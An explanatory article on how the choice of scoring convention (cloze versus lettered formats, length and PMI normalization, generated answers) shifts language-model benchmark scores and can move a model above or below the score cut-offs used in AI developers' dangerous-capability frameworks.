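# How the way answers are scored changes AI benchmark results and dangerous-capability thresholds

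## How an answer becomes a score, and how a score meets a threshold

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of AI language models use benchmarks to track progress, compare models, and look for signs that a model has gained abilities that could help someone do serious harm. The result usually appears as a single percentage, which depends on choices about how to lay out the question, whether to show the model the possible answers, what to read from its output, and how to turn that reading into a mark. Together, these choices make up the scoring convention. They include the prompt format, meaning the wording, layout, labels, option order and solved examples around a question. A format shift is a change in the same model's score on the same questions when only the scoring convention or the prompt format changes.

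Changing the answer format can change a model's score considerably. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Mistral-7B, an open model, on the harder part of ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. The model scored 50.1% when its choice was determined by the probabilities it assigned to the answer texts, and 72.4% when it had to pick a letter. Both scores are valid, but they come from different measurements.

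### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in some text and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). A standard operation called the softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and the system draws the next token according to those probabilities. It repeats these steps to produce sentences.

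An evaluator can grade an answer the model writes, or supply an answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as answers get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. For example, the natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.05 is about −3.0, and that of 0.001 is about −6.9.

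Calculating the probability of an answer takes little compute and doesn't require the model to generate any text. Biderman and colleagues' program adds the answer to the end of the question, runs the combined text through the model once, and reads off the probability of each answer token.

### Ways to put the same question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main formats with a school question about what Earth's core is mostly made of: basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

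Under cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The program appends each of the four answer texts separately and computes its probability as a continuation, so the options never appear together. According to Gu and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers introduced the method when they evaluated GPT-3 in 2020 because the model performed much better with it than with the exam layout. A model trained only to continue text is unlikely to follow a list of options with just the letter "B". However, cloze scoring doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

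In lettered scoring, as in a human multiple-choice exam, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and the model is marked on the letter it chooses. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) argued for this approach in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. It lets the model compare the options, and an oddly worded answer is no longer penalised for its wording. It also needs only one run per question, while cloze scoring needs one per option. But the model must also be able to match each letter to its option, which is a separate skill. When Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, it favoured A. It still favoured A when they reversed the order and French beans became option A.

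Programs also differ in how they read the letter. Some compare the probabilities of the four letters and ignore every other token. HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, lets the model write its reply. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Metrics* that a model then loses the mark if its most probable next token is not one of the four letters, even when it ranks the right letter above the other three.

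A hybrid method lists the options in the prompt but scores the full answer texts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) puts a dash before each option, while Biderman and colleagues keep the letters. Keeping the letters allows a clean comparison with letter scoring, because the prompt stays the same and only the scored string changes. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Mistral-7B scored 48.3% by answer text and 58.6% by letter.

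Generated-answer scoring gives the model no options, so it cannot get to the right answer by spotting the odd one out. The model writes an answer in its own words, and a person or a second model compares it with a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call the version with a second model "answer matching". They distinguish it from the common practice of asking a second model whether an answer is correct without giving it the reference, which is usually a harder task.

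When a question has no answer options, the difficulty is in the marking. People can express the same content in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of the field. The question also has to be specific enough to have one right answer. A model could answer the question about Earth's core with "iron and nickel" or just "metal", and the marker would have to decide whether either counts as "iron".

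### The formulas

Let *q* be the question and *a* an answer made of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The basic quantity in cloze scoring is the raw sum of log-probabilities:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The other scores adjust this sum. Here *m*, *c* and *b* are the answer's length in tokens, characters and bytes, and *u* is a neutral prompt without the question.

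| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | $\ell(a)$ |
| Per token | $\ell(a) / m$ |
| Per character | $\ell(a) / c$ |
| Per byte | $\ell(a) / b$ |
| PMI | $\ell(a) - \log P(a \mid u)$ |

Whichever score the evaluator adopts, the option with the highest value counts as the model's choice.

The three divisions are forms of length normalization. Every further token adds another negative number, so the raw sum favours short answers. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average that depends on how a particular model splits up text. EleutherAI, the research group behind the widely used benchmark program lm-evaluation-harness, points out in a short note, *Multiple Choice Normalization*, that two models could assign exactly the same probability to every string and still get different per-token scores. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this. The two counts agree for plain English text but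 differ for accented letters and many other scripts, where one character takes several bytes. EleutherAI describes the program's normalized accuracy as a per-byte score, but Pimentel and colleagues report that in practice it divides by characters.

PMI normalization addresses a different distortion, which is that some answers are improbable simply because people rarely use those words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that interprets the question correctly will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". The paper also describes GPT-3 choosing "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North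 America, then switching to "Canada" when the correct option was rewritten as "U.S. of A."

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. The difference measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The evaluator has to choose a neutral prompt to replace the question. Some use an empty string, some use the word "Answer:", and others use a phrase fitted to the task, as Holtzman and colleagues prefer. PMI also requires two runs per option instead of one.

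These adjustments change scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), an English-only model with about one billion parameters scored 71.6% on the easier part of ARC by raw sum, 66.6% per character, 65.7% per token and 61.2% by PMI. Researchers disagree about which normalization is best, and the ranking of the four methods varies by benchmark.

Each answer usually earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the benchmark score is the average, called accuracy. Qian and colleagues also test rules that give partial credit based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Under these rules, a model's score can rise before it gets any more questions right.

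### One question, four answers

Suppose the question is "What do honeybees turn into honey?" and the correct answer is nectar. The log-probabilities below are invented. Bold marks the highest value in each column of scores.

| Option | Log-probability of the letter | Characters | Raw sum | Per character | Log-probability without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Water | −2.1 | 5 | **−3.0** | −0.60 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
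| B. Nectar | **−0.6** | 6 | −3.4 | −0.57 | −9.4 | 6.0 |
| C. Pollen from the flowers | −1.7 | 23 | −7.2 | **−0.31** | −12.2 | 5.0 |
| D. Beeswax | −3.0 | 7 | −5.7 | −0.81 | −12.9 | **7.2** |

The raw sum picks water, a short and common word. Dividing by characters picks the pollen, because the end of a long phrase is easy to predict from its beginning. After "Pollen from the", the word "flowers" barely lowers the sum. PMI picks beeswax, which is a rare word in general but becomes about 1,300 times more probable when honeybees are mentioned, compared with about 400 times for nectar. PMI thus favours answers related to the topic, whether or not they answer the question. Only scoring by the letter picks the right answer here, but with different invented numbers, any of the other methods could just as easily do so.

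Per-token scores depend on the model's vocabulary, which determines how many tokens each answer contains. If "Nectar" is two tokens, "Beeswax" three and "Pollen from the flowers" five, the pollen answer scores highest, at −7.2 / 5 = −1.44. If "Pollen" were one token instead of two and every answer kept the same probability, the pollen answer would score −7.2 / 4 = −1.80, below nectar's −3.4 / 2 = −1.70. The model would then be marked right instead of wrong.

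When the raw sums are converted back from logarithms, nectar has about 38% of the four options' combined probability. A partial-credit rule that uses this share as the score gives the model 0.38, while accuracy gives it 0. Under generated-answer scoring, the model might write "the sugary liquid in flowers". A program that checks for the word "nectar" would mark this wrong, but most people would mark it right.

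### Who can see the probabilities

Cloze scoring requires the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone who can download a model can compute these probabilities. Outsiders testing a commercial model that runs on the company's computers depend on what the company's interface returns.

A model's API often returns too little information to score answers by probability. Chauvin and colleagues queried OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities on request. Those endpoints gave them only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position of the model's own reply. That may be enough to compare the letters A to D, which a capable model will usually rank near the top, but it doesn't give the probability of "Pollen from the flowers" if the model was about to write something else. For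 this reason, lm-evaluation-harness runs probability-based tasks only through older-style completion interfaces, not chat interfaces, according to its *API Model Backend* documentation.

The largest companies have tended to restrict access to log-probabilities further. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never offered them and OpenAI dropped them for its GPT-5 models, while Google supplied the top 20. Google may have changed its policy since then. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not. Availability is therefore worth checking for each model version.

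Outside evaluators of closed models therefore rely mostly on what those models write. lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats* includes a template with an instruction to end the response with a fixed sentence naming a letter, which a program can then extract. Biderman and colleagues warn that the resulting score depends on both the model's knowledge of the answer and its compliance with the formatting instruction. If a small open model has a cloze score and a large closed one has a score for written letters, the gap between them also combines a difference in ability with the effect of the different formats.

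### Capability thresholds and cut-offs

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The thresholds are usually described in words. For example, a model might reach one if it gives substantial help to an untrained person who wants to make a weapon.

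A cut-off is a test score that the developer treats as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Similarly, the pass mark on a driving theory exam is a sign that someone may be able to drive safely, which is what the law requires. An examiner who rewrote the exam would expect to reconsider the pass mark.

Developers rely on indirect tests because they can rarely observe a dangerous ability directly. A realistic trial of whether a model helps people cause mass harm would be slow and expensive, and the most realistic version would be a crime. A question set takes hours, and anyone can repeat it on the next model. Human specialists can take it too, and their score, the expert baseline, often becomes the cut-off. One widely used set is WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the documentation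 for a public implementation of the test, calls it a "proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge". The model answers each question with a letter, and its score is the share it gets right. Knowledge is only one part of the ability that a capability threshold describes, so applying the threshold means inferring knowledge from the answers and then ability from the knowledge. The weight companies place on such scores varies between frameworks.

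A cut-off is meaningful only together with a scoring convention. Suppose the cut-off is 60% on a four-option test, and a model can answer half of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If it answers by choosing a letter, it scores 50% plus a quarter of the remaining 50%, or 62.5%, which is above the cut-off. If it has to write its answers without seeing the options, it scores about 50%, which is below. Real models do not guess at random, and a change of format can raise or lower their scores, but the example shows how a model can move above or below a cut-off with no change in its knowledge.

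In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied models before and after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They point out that an error of the same size on both sides of a comparison can shrink the measured difference, but only an error that differs between the two sides can create or reverse one. Compression changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on the same 2,000 questions by +9.8 points under length-normalized cloze scoring, by a statistically insignificant +0.8 under the raw sum, and by −13.6 under lettered scoring. Someone deciding whether the compressed model was good enough to use would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the scoring method.

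The same reasoning applies to a cut-off. If the experts and the model answer under the same scoring convention, and a new convention would move both scores equally, the developer can switch and reach the same verdict. The verdict may change if the new convention moves the model's score by ten points and the experts' by two, or if the developer changes the scoring but leaves the cut-off where it was.

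## The view that one fixed scoring standard is enough

Some researchers attribute format shifts to poor record-keeping. They argue that scores disagree because people run the same benchmark in different ways and leave out the details. They propose publishing one procedure, giving a reason for each choice in it, and persuading everyone to use it. Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, make the fullest case for this view with OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain lm-evaluation-harness, hold a looser version. Their program lets users change any setting but provides a carefully chosen default for each benchmark, and they want every paper to publish its prompts and code.

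### The disorder in published scores

Gu and colleagues collected scores from different sources for the same models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The selection below comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face), the papers that introduced Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, Meta's fact sheet for Llama 3, and OLMES. An asterisk marks an OLMES score from lettered scoring.

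| | Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral paper | Llama 3 fact sheet | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in prompt | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Format | cloze | cloze | probably cloze | lettered | better of the two |
| Falcon-7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | – | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 67.6 | 67.3* |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | – | 78.6* |
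| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | 78.6 | 79.3* |

Llama 3 8B scores 60.2% on the leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's fact sheet, though both results are labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B score about the same on the leaderboard but 11 points apart in the fact sheet. The number of solved examples explains little of the difference between the two sources. When Gu and colleagues used lettered scoring with five examples instead of 25, their results for the three Llama models were within about a point of Meta's.

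MMLU had caused similar confusion in 2023. As Biderman and colleagues recount, Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues compared three programs for running it: the benchmark's original code, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. The programs produced widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Pimentel and colleagues later found a similar effect while holding the prompts fixed. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Mistral-7B beat the much larger Llama2-70B by 64.6% to 61.2% when scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, but lost by 54.0% to 65.4% when scored by the summed log-probabilities of the full answers.

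Biderman and colleagues compare the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone. ARC and several other popular tests are older than the practice of prompting language models, so they have no official code for it, and each laboratory wrote its own. Biderman and colleagues suspect that the developers of Mistral and Llama used lettered scoring on ARC, because only a lettered prompt reproduced the published scores they checked. They consider the choice reasonable, but the technical reports did not mention it, which misled people who tried to replicate the results. Developers also have a commercial motive to be vague, since a high score helps sell a model.

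To set defaults, they first follow any procedure that the people who train models agree on. If there is none, they use an unambiguous official implementation, then the common practice of evaluators, and finally their own preference among the options in use. They say they put trainers first because trainers are hard to persuade and some publish scores for models that nobody else can run. Outsiders who want a comparison then have to copy the trainers' setup, even if they disagree with it.

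### What OLMES prescribes

OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Gu and colleagues developed it on 15 base models, meaning models trained to continue text and not yet tuned to follow instructions. For each benchmark, the evaluator works through the following steps:

1. Take the test questions, or the validation questions if the test answers are not public. If there are more than 1,500, draw 1,000 with a fixed random seed. (MMLU is an exception, and keeps all 14,042.)
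2. Lay out each question with the given wording, in most cases "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it. In the lettered version, put a space before each option's letter, so that "A" in the list and "A" in the answer are the same token.
3. Put the same five solved examples before every question. Gu and colleagues picked these by hand and spread the correct answers over the letters, because a model that sees four As in a row may learn to say A.
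4. Score the model by cloze, with the normalization assigned to that benchmark, and separately by letter.
5. Report the higher of the two scores.

The last step is included because neither format works for all models. Pythia-1B, a small model, scores 63.4% on ARC-Easy by cloze but 24.0% by letter, about what guessing would give. Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter but only 69.0% by cloze. Gu and colleagues saw the higher-scoring format change within a single training run. Their OLMo-7B-0424 model's MMLU score by letter stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its cloze score, which levelled off.

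To assign a normalization to each benchmark, they tried all four on every model. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 models.

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | per character |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | raw sum |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI |
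| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | per character |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | per character |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | per character |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | per character |

The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, scores the same continuation after different prompts, so normalization makes no difference to it.

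The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a passage, and on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, the three adjusted scores are nearly the same. Gu and colleagues usually chose the rule that gave the highest scores. On MMLU, however, they passed over PMI, which was best for slightly more of the models, because it requires extra computation. BoolQ's only answers are "yes" and "no", and dividing by the number of characters raises some models' scores only because "yes" is one letter longer. Gu and colleagues considered that an accident and kept the raw sum.

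On average, models score at most 1.1 points lower under the assigned rule than under the best rule for each model. The gap can be larger for individual models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores 69.9% on CommonsenseQA with the prescribed PMI normalization and 74.2% with per-character normalization.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether small departures from the standard would change the scores. They changed the punctuation and wording of the prompt, replaced three of the five examples, and then did both, for five models on three benchmarks. The average over the four versions differed from the original score by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than one. They concluded that running every test four times was not worth the extra computation, and they decided against rotating the options through all the letter positions for the same reason.

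### Why raw sums favor short answers and division can favor long ones

The weakest part of any such standard is the normalization, because the common methods all have known faults. Length is the simplest case. Suppose that an answer of *m* tokens has a fixed cost *f*, for settling on what to say, and a further cost *r* for each token:

$$\ell(a) = -(f + r\,m) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\ell(a)}{m} = -r - \frac{f}{m}$$

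The raw sum falls by *r* with every extra token, while the per-token score rises with length because a longer answer spreads the fixed penalty *f* over more tokens. With *f* = 2 and *r* = 1, an answer of two tokens has a raw sum of −4 and an answer of eight tokens has −10. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −2.00 and −1.25. The shorter answer therefore ranks higher by raw sum but lower by per-token score, even though the two answers differ only in length.

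Fixed overheads of this kind are plausible, as "Pollen from the flowers" showed in the honeybee example. Division is fair only if *f* is zero, though it is nearly fair if all the answers are long.

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier, when systems that ranked sentences by raw sums produced translations that were too short. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists a constant reward γ for each word as an alternative to division. In the example above, a reward of 1 per token gives both answers a score of −2.

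On real benchmarks, dividing the raw sum by the number of characters in an answer can raise or lower accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B chose wrongly on HellaSwag under the raw sum, it tended to choose endings that were too short. Dividing by the number of characters reduced this bias and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 81.0%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same division introduced a length bias and lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 42.9% to 38.3%.

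The format may explain the difference. Pimentel and colleagues describe a method that scores the letter together with the answer text. Gu and colleagues point out that when the prompt lists the options, the first few tokens identify the choice and the remaining ones each have a probability close to one. In that case *r* is nearly zero, so the raw sum has almost no length penalty and dividing by length favors long answers.

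A model can also have a length bias that doesn't come from adding up log-probabilities. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on 200 examples where the right option was short and a wrong one was long. A bias toward the long option appeared in the model's middle layers, well before it produced any output. The paper attributes this to a pattern learned in training that links length with confidence. A better formula for combining token probabilities would not remove this bias.

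### Competition between wordings

PMI normalization corrects for rare wordings, such as "whirlpool bath", losing probability to more common ones. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition and compared scoring rules on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. PMI gave the best or joint best score on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% under the raw sum to 58.0%.

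Holtzman and colleagues also tested this explanation on COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 scored "it was crowded" higher. The researchers then reversed the item and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause. The scored text was now the same for both options, so unusual wording could not lower either option's score.

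The reversal removed the effect of wording in this example. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30 AM" had one of about −20, making the second answer about 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, both had a log-probability of about −12.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason the raw sum does badly, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Reversing the items raised the raw sum's accuracy for four of the eight models, left one unchanged and lowered it for three. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original items reached 89.2%. Reversed sentences often read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

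PMI does poorly when an answer's own plausibility is a useful clue. HellaSwag's wrong endings, which a language model wrote, tend to stay on topic but read oddly, and PMI discounts that oddness. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% on HellaSwag with PMI and 77.2% with per-token scoring. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases from science lessons, and the raw sum did best, with 73.5% against 63.3% for PMI. PMI also trails on both benchmarks in Gu and colleagues' averages from a later set of models. This is good evidence that the right normalization depends on how the options were written, and it supports choosing a normalization for each benchmark.

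### A prior on answer length

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a scoring rule called Bayesian accuracy. The rule computes the probability that each option is the answer, given an explicit prior over answer length, which is the probability assigned to each length before reading the question.

A rule of this kind follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines. The derivation here is a reconstruction from that principle, and Oostermeijer's own formula may differ in detail. Let *p*(*i*) be the prior probability that option *i* is correct, and *P*(*a*ᵢ) the probability the model gives to the option's text without the question. Then:

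$$P(i \mid q) \;\propto\; p(i)\,P(q \mid a_i) \;\propto\; p(i)\,\frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{P(a_i)}$$

Taking logarithms gives a score for each option:

$$\text{score}(i) = \ell(a_i) - \log P(a_i) + \log p(i)$$

Two familiar scoring rules are special cases. If every option is equally likely to be correct, the last term is the same for all of them and the score is PMI. The score is the raw sum if *p*(*i*) is proportional to *P*(*a*ᵢ), which assumes that common phrases are correct more often than rare ones.

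A third rule comes from letting both quantities depend only on length. Suppose that log *P*(*a*ᵢ) falls by a constant γ with each token, and that the prior for an option of *m*ᵢ tokens is π(*m*ᵢ). Apart from a constant, the score becomes:

$$\text{score}(i) = \ell(a_i) + \gamma\, m_i + \log \pi(m_i)$$

With a flat prior, this is the per-word reward from machine translation. It removes any linear length effect and doesn't require a second run of the model. The assumption about γ is crude, but Holtzman and colleagues give a reason to think it is roughly right. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly indicates how rare the phrase is. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this may be why length normalization works at all.

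The invented honeybee question shows the rule in use, with the same token counts as before. A straight line fitted to the four raw sums falls by about 1.12 per token, which can serve as γ. (A real evaluator would fit it to a whole benchmark.)

| Option | Tokens | Raw sum | Per token | Raw sum + 1.12 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | **−3.0** | −3.00 | −1.88 |
| Nectar | 2 | −3.4 | −1.70 | **−1.16** |
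| Pollen from the flowers | 5 | −7.2 | **−1.44** | −1.60 |
| Beeswax | 3 | −5.7 | −1.90 | −2.34 |

Nectar now has the highest probability, at about 41%. The rule picks nectar for any γ between 0.4 and about 1.27, water below that range, and the pollen above it, so the choice depends on the estimate of γ.

Oostermeijer found that length normalization frequently overcorrects, and that Bayesian accuracy had consistently less length bias than the raw sum or the normalized score, across benchmarks and numbers of solved examples. However, a scoring rule can be less biased without marking more answers right. A correction based only on length also doesn't fix the problem in the whirlpool bath example.

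The prior can also inflate scores. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's first version, the correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, when chance would give 25%. Lengthening 136 of the wrong answers reduced this to 43.2%. An evaluator who fitted π to such a test would favor long options and raise every model's score by exploiting a flaw in the questions. A flat prior avoids this. Dividing by length could benefit from the same flaw, so a higher score is weak evidence that a normalization is fairer. Gu and colleagues relied on scores for several of their choices.

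Researchers are still developing these scoring rules. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that superficial features of the options affect both raw and length-normalized scores. They propose another measure of how much the question changes an answer's probability. It is similar to PMI and stayed stable when they altered the options. A standard fixed in 2024 could not have included this measure or Bayesian accuracy, and each revision to the standard would make new scores no longer comparable with older ones.

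### Comparable scores and correct scores

The main objection to relying on one fixed scoring standard is that it makes scores comparable without showing that they are correct. If every laboratory weighed its samples on the same faulty scale, their results would be consistent but wrong.

Biderman and colleagues give the best example of how a shared scoring standard can make results comparable and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Their group's open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, scores 72.4% on ARC-Easy with cloze scoring and 26.5% with lettered scoring. They ask what would have happened if OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had made lettered scoring the norm in 2020. Researchers would have seen a model performing at chance level, and might well have blamed the training data and spent months trying to repair it.

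Developers can also tune a model to a fixed format without improving the abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure. Biderman and colleagues report that some people did this with the Open LLM Leaderboard, matching its exact format down to the separator tokens. A standard also doesn't remove shortcuts that let models answer from the options alone. The choice of standard can decide the result, since researchers in Oslo have found two reasonable setups that rank the same models in nearly reverse order.

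People who propose scoring standards also disagree with each other. Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average MMLU scores over all questions, as the official code does. Gu and colleagues follow Meta and average over the 57 subjects, because this better represents the range of fields. The two averages differ by at most 1.6 points in their results, but both groups have a reason for their choice, and no experiment could settle which is right.

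Gu and colleagues have a good reply to the GPT-NeoX example. OLMES runs both formats and keeps the better score, so it would have reported the 72.4%. They argue that their settings are at least as reasonable and fair as the many others in use, and that they have written down their reasons for choosing them. They see no duty to accommodate a model that can only handle one peculiar style of label, since a good model should cope with any sensible prompt. Biderman and colleagues take the more modest view that no scoring method is correct in itself, only best for a given purpose. They want evaluators to publish a default and also report how scores vary across prompts.

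This reply works for Gu and colleagues' purpose, which is to evaluate each base model fairly and let others reproduce the result. It works less well for measuring the gaps between models, because OLMES includes two scoring methods. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B gets 49.7% from cloze scoring and Mistral-7B gets 78.6% from lettered scoring, a gap of 28.9 points. The gap is 9.9 points with cloze scoring for both models and 51.4 with lettered scoring for both. All three figures are reproducible and put Mistral-7B ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the scoring method.

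For a cut-off, the size of a model's score matters as well as its rank. A published standard would at least stop a developer from changing the scoring between models unnoticed, but it would not show that the cut-off is at the right level for the format in use. OLMES is also limited to base models that answer multiple-choice questions, while safety frameworks mostly deal with other systems. Gu and colleagues leave written answers, step-by-step reasoning and chat-model prompting to future work.

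## The view that different question formats measure different abilities

Some researchers argue that picking a letter, assigning a probability to each answer text and writing an answer are different tasks that draw on partly different skills. They therefore reject the assumption behind a shared standard, that the formats are versions of one test and the choice between them is mostly a matter of convention. In their view, an agreed procedure can make scores repeatable but can't make one format measure what another does. They disagree about which format to use. Some favor letters, some written answers, and some would choose question by question.

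### Tying an answer to its letter

Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for the skill of matching an answer to its letter. They measure it by asking a model the same question with the options in every possible order, which gives 24 versions of a four-option question. They compute the share of versions in which the model picks its most frequent answer. A model that always says A gets 25%, because each answer is labelled A in a quarter of the versions. A model that always picks the same answer gets 100% even if that answer is wrong, so the measure doesn't depend on knowledge.

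On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25% for consistency. Codex and the largest InstructGPT were about twice as consistent as GPT-3. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on computer code, and InstructGPT by training it further to follow instructions. The difference also appears in accuracy. The table shows the best of three cloze scores (raw, length-normalized and PMI) next to the lettered score, with five solved examples in the prompt.

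| | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, lettered | Codex, cloze | Codex, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

Codex beats GPT-3 on OpenBookQA by 8.2 points under cloze scoring and by 41.6 under lettered scoring. Training on code is unlikely to have taught Codex that much elementary science, so most of the larger gap probably comes from better binding of letters to answers. Codex scored higher with lettered scoring than with cloze scoring on 16 of 20 datasets, and the average gain across all 20 was 9.7 points.

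Research on the inner workings of models also suggests that binding is a separate step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a model first selecting an answer and then attaching a symbol to it. Earlier work that it reviews suggests that the model may encode the answer's position in the list and then produce the matching letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses an artificial task to separate knowing the answer from being able to give it as a letter, and identifies a bias toward particular labels as one reason binding fails.

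### Preferences for letters and positions

Some models tend to choose certain options regardless of their content. In a small example from *PageRecall* (2026), a system answering 50 questions chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was also the last option, so these counts don't show whether the system favored the letter or the final position. Separating the two effects requires varying letter and position independently, for instance by listing option D first. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) finds that the letter is the main cause. The effect of position is less regular and varies with the model and the task.

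How much this matters for a score depends on the answer key. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses the rest. Let *g*ᵢ be the share of its guesses that go to letter *i*, and *k*ᵢ the share of correct answers that sit at that letter. Its expected score is:

$$K + (1-K)\sum_i g_i\,k_i$$

If the key is balanced over four letters, every *k*ᵢ is 1/4 and the sum is 1/4 no matter which letters the model favors. With *K* at 50%, the score is 62.5%. If instead 40% of the correct answers are A and the model always guesses A, the score rises to 70%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the balanced case. Some models avoided option D, but their ordinary scores were very close to their average over four runs that put the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn.

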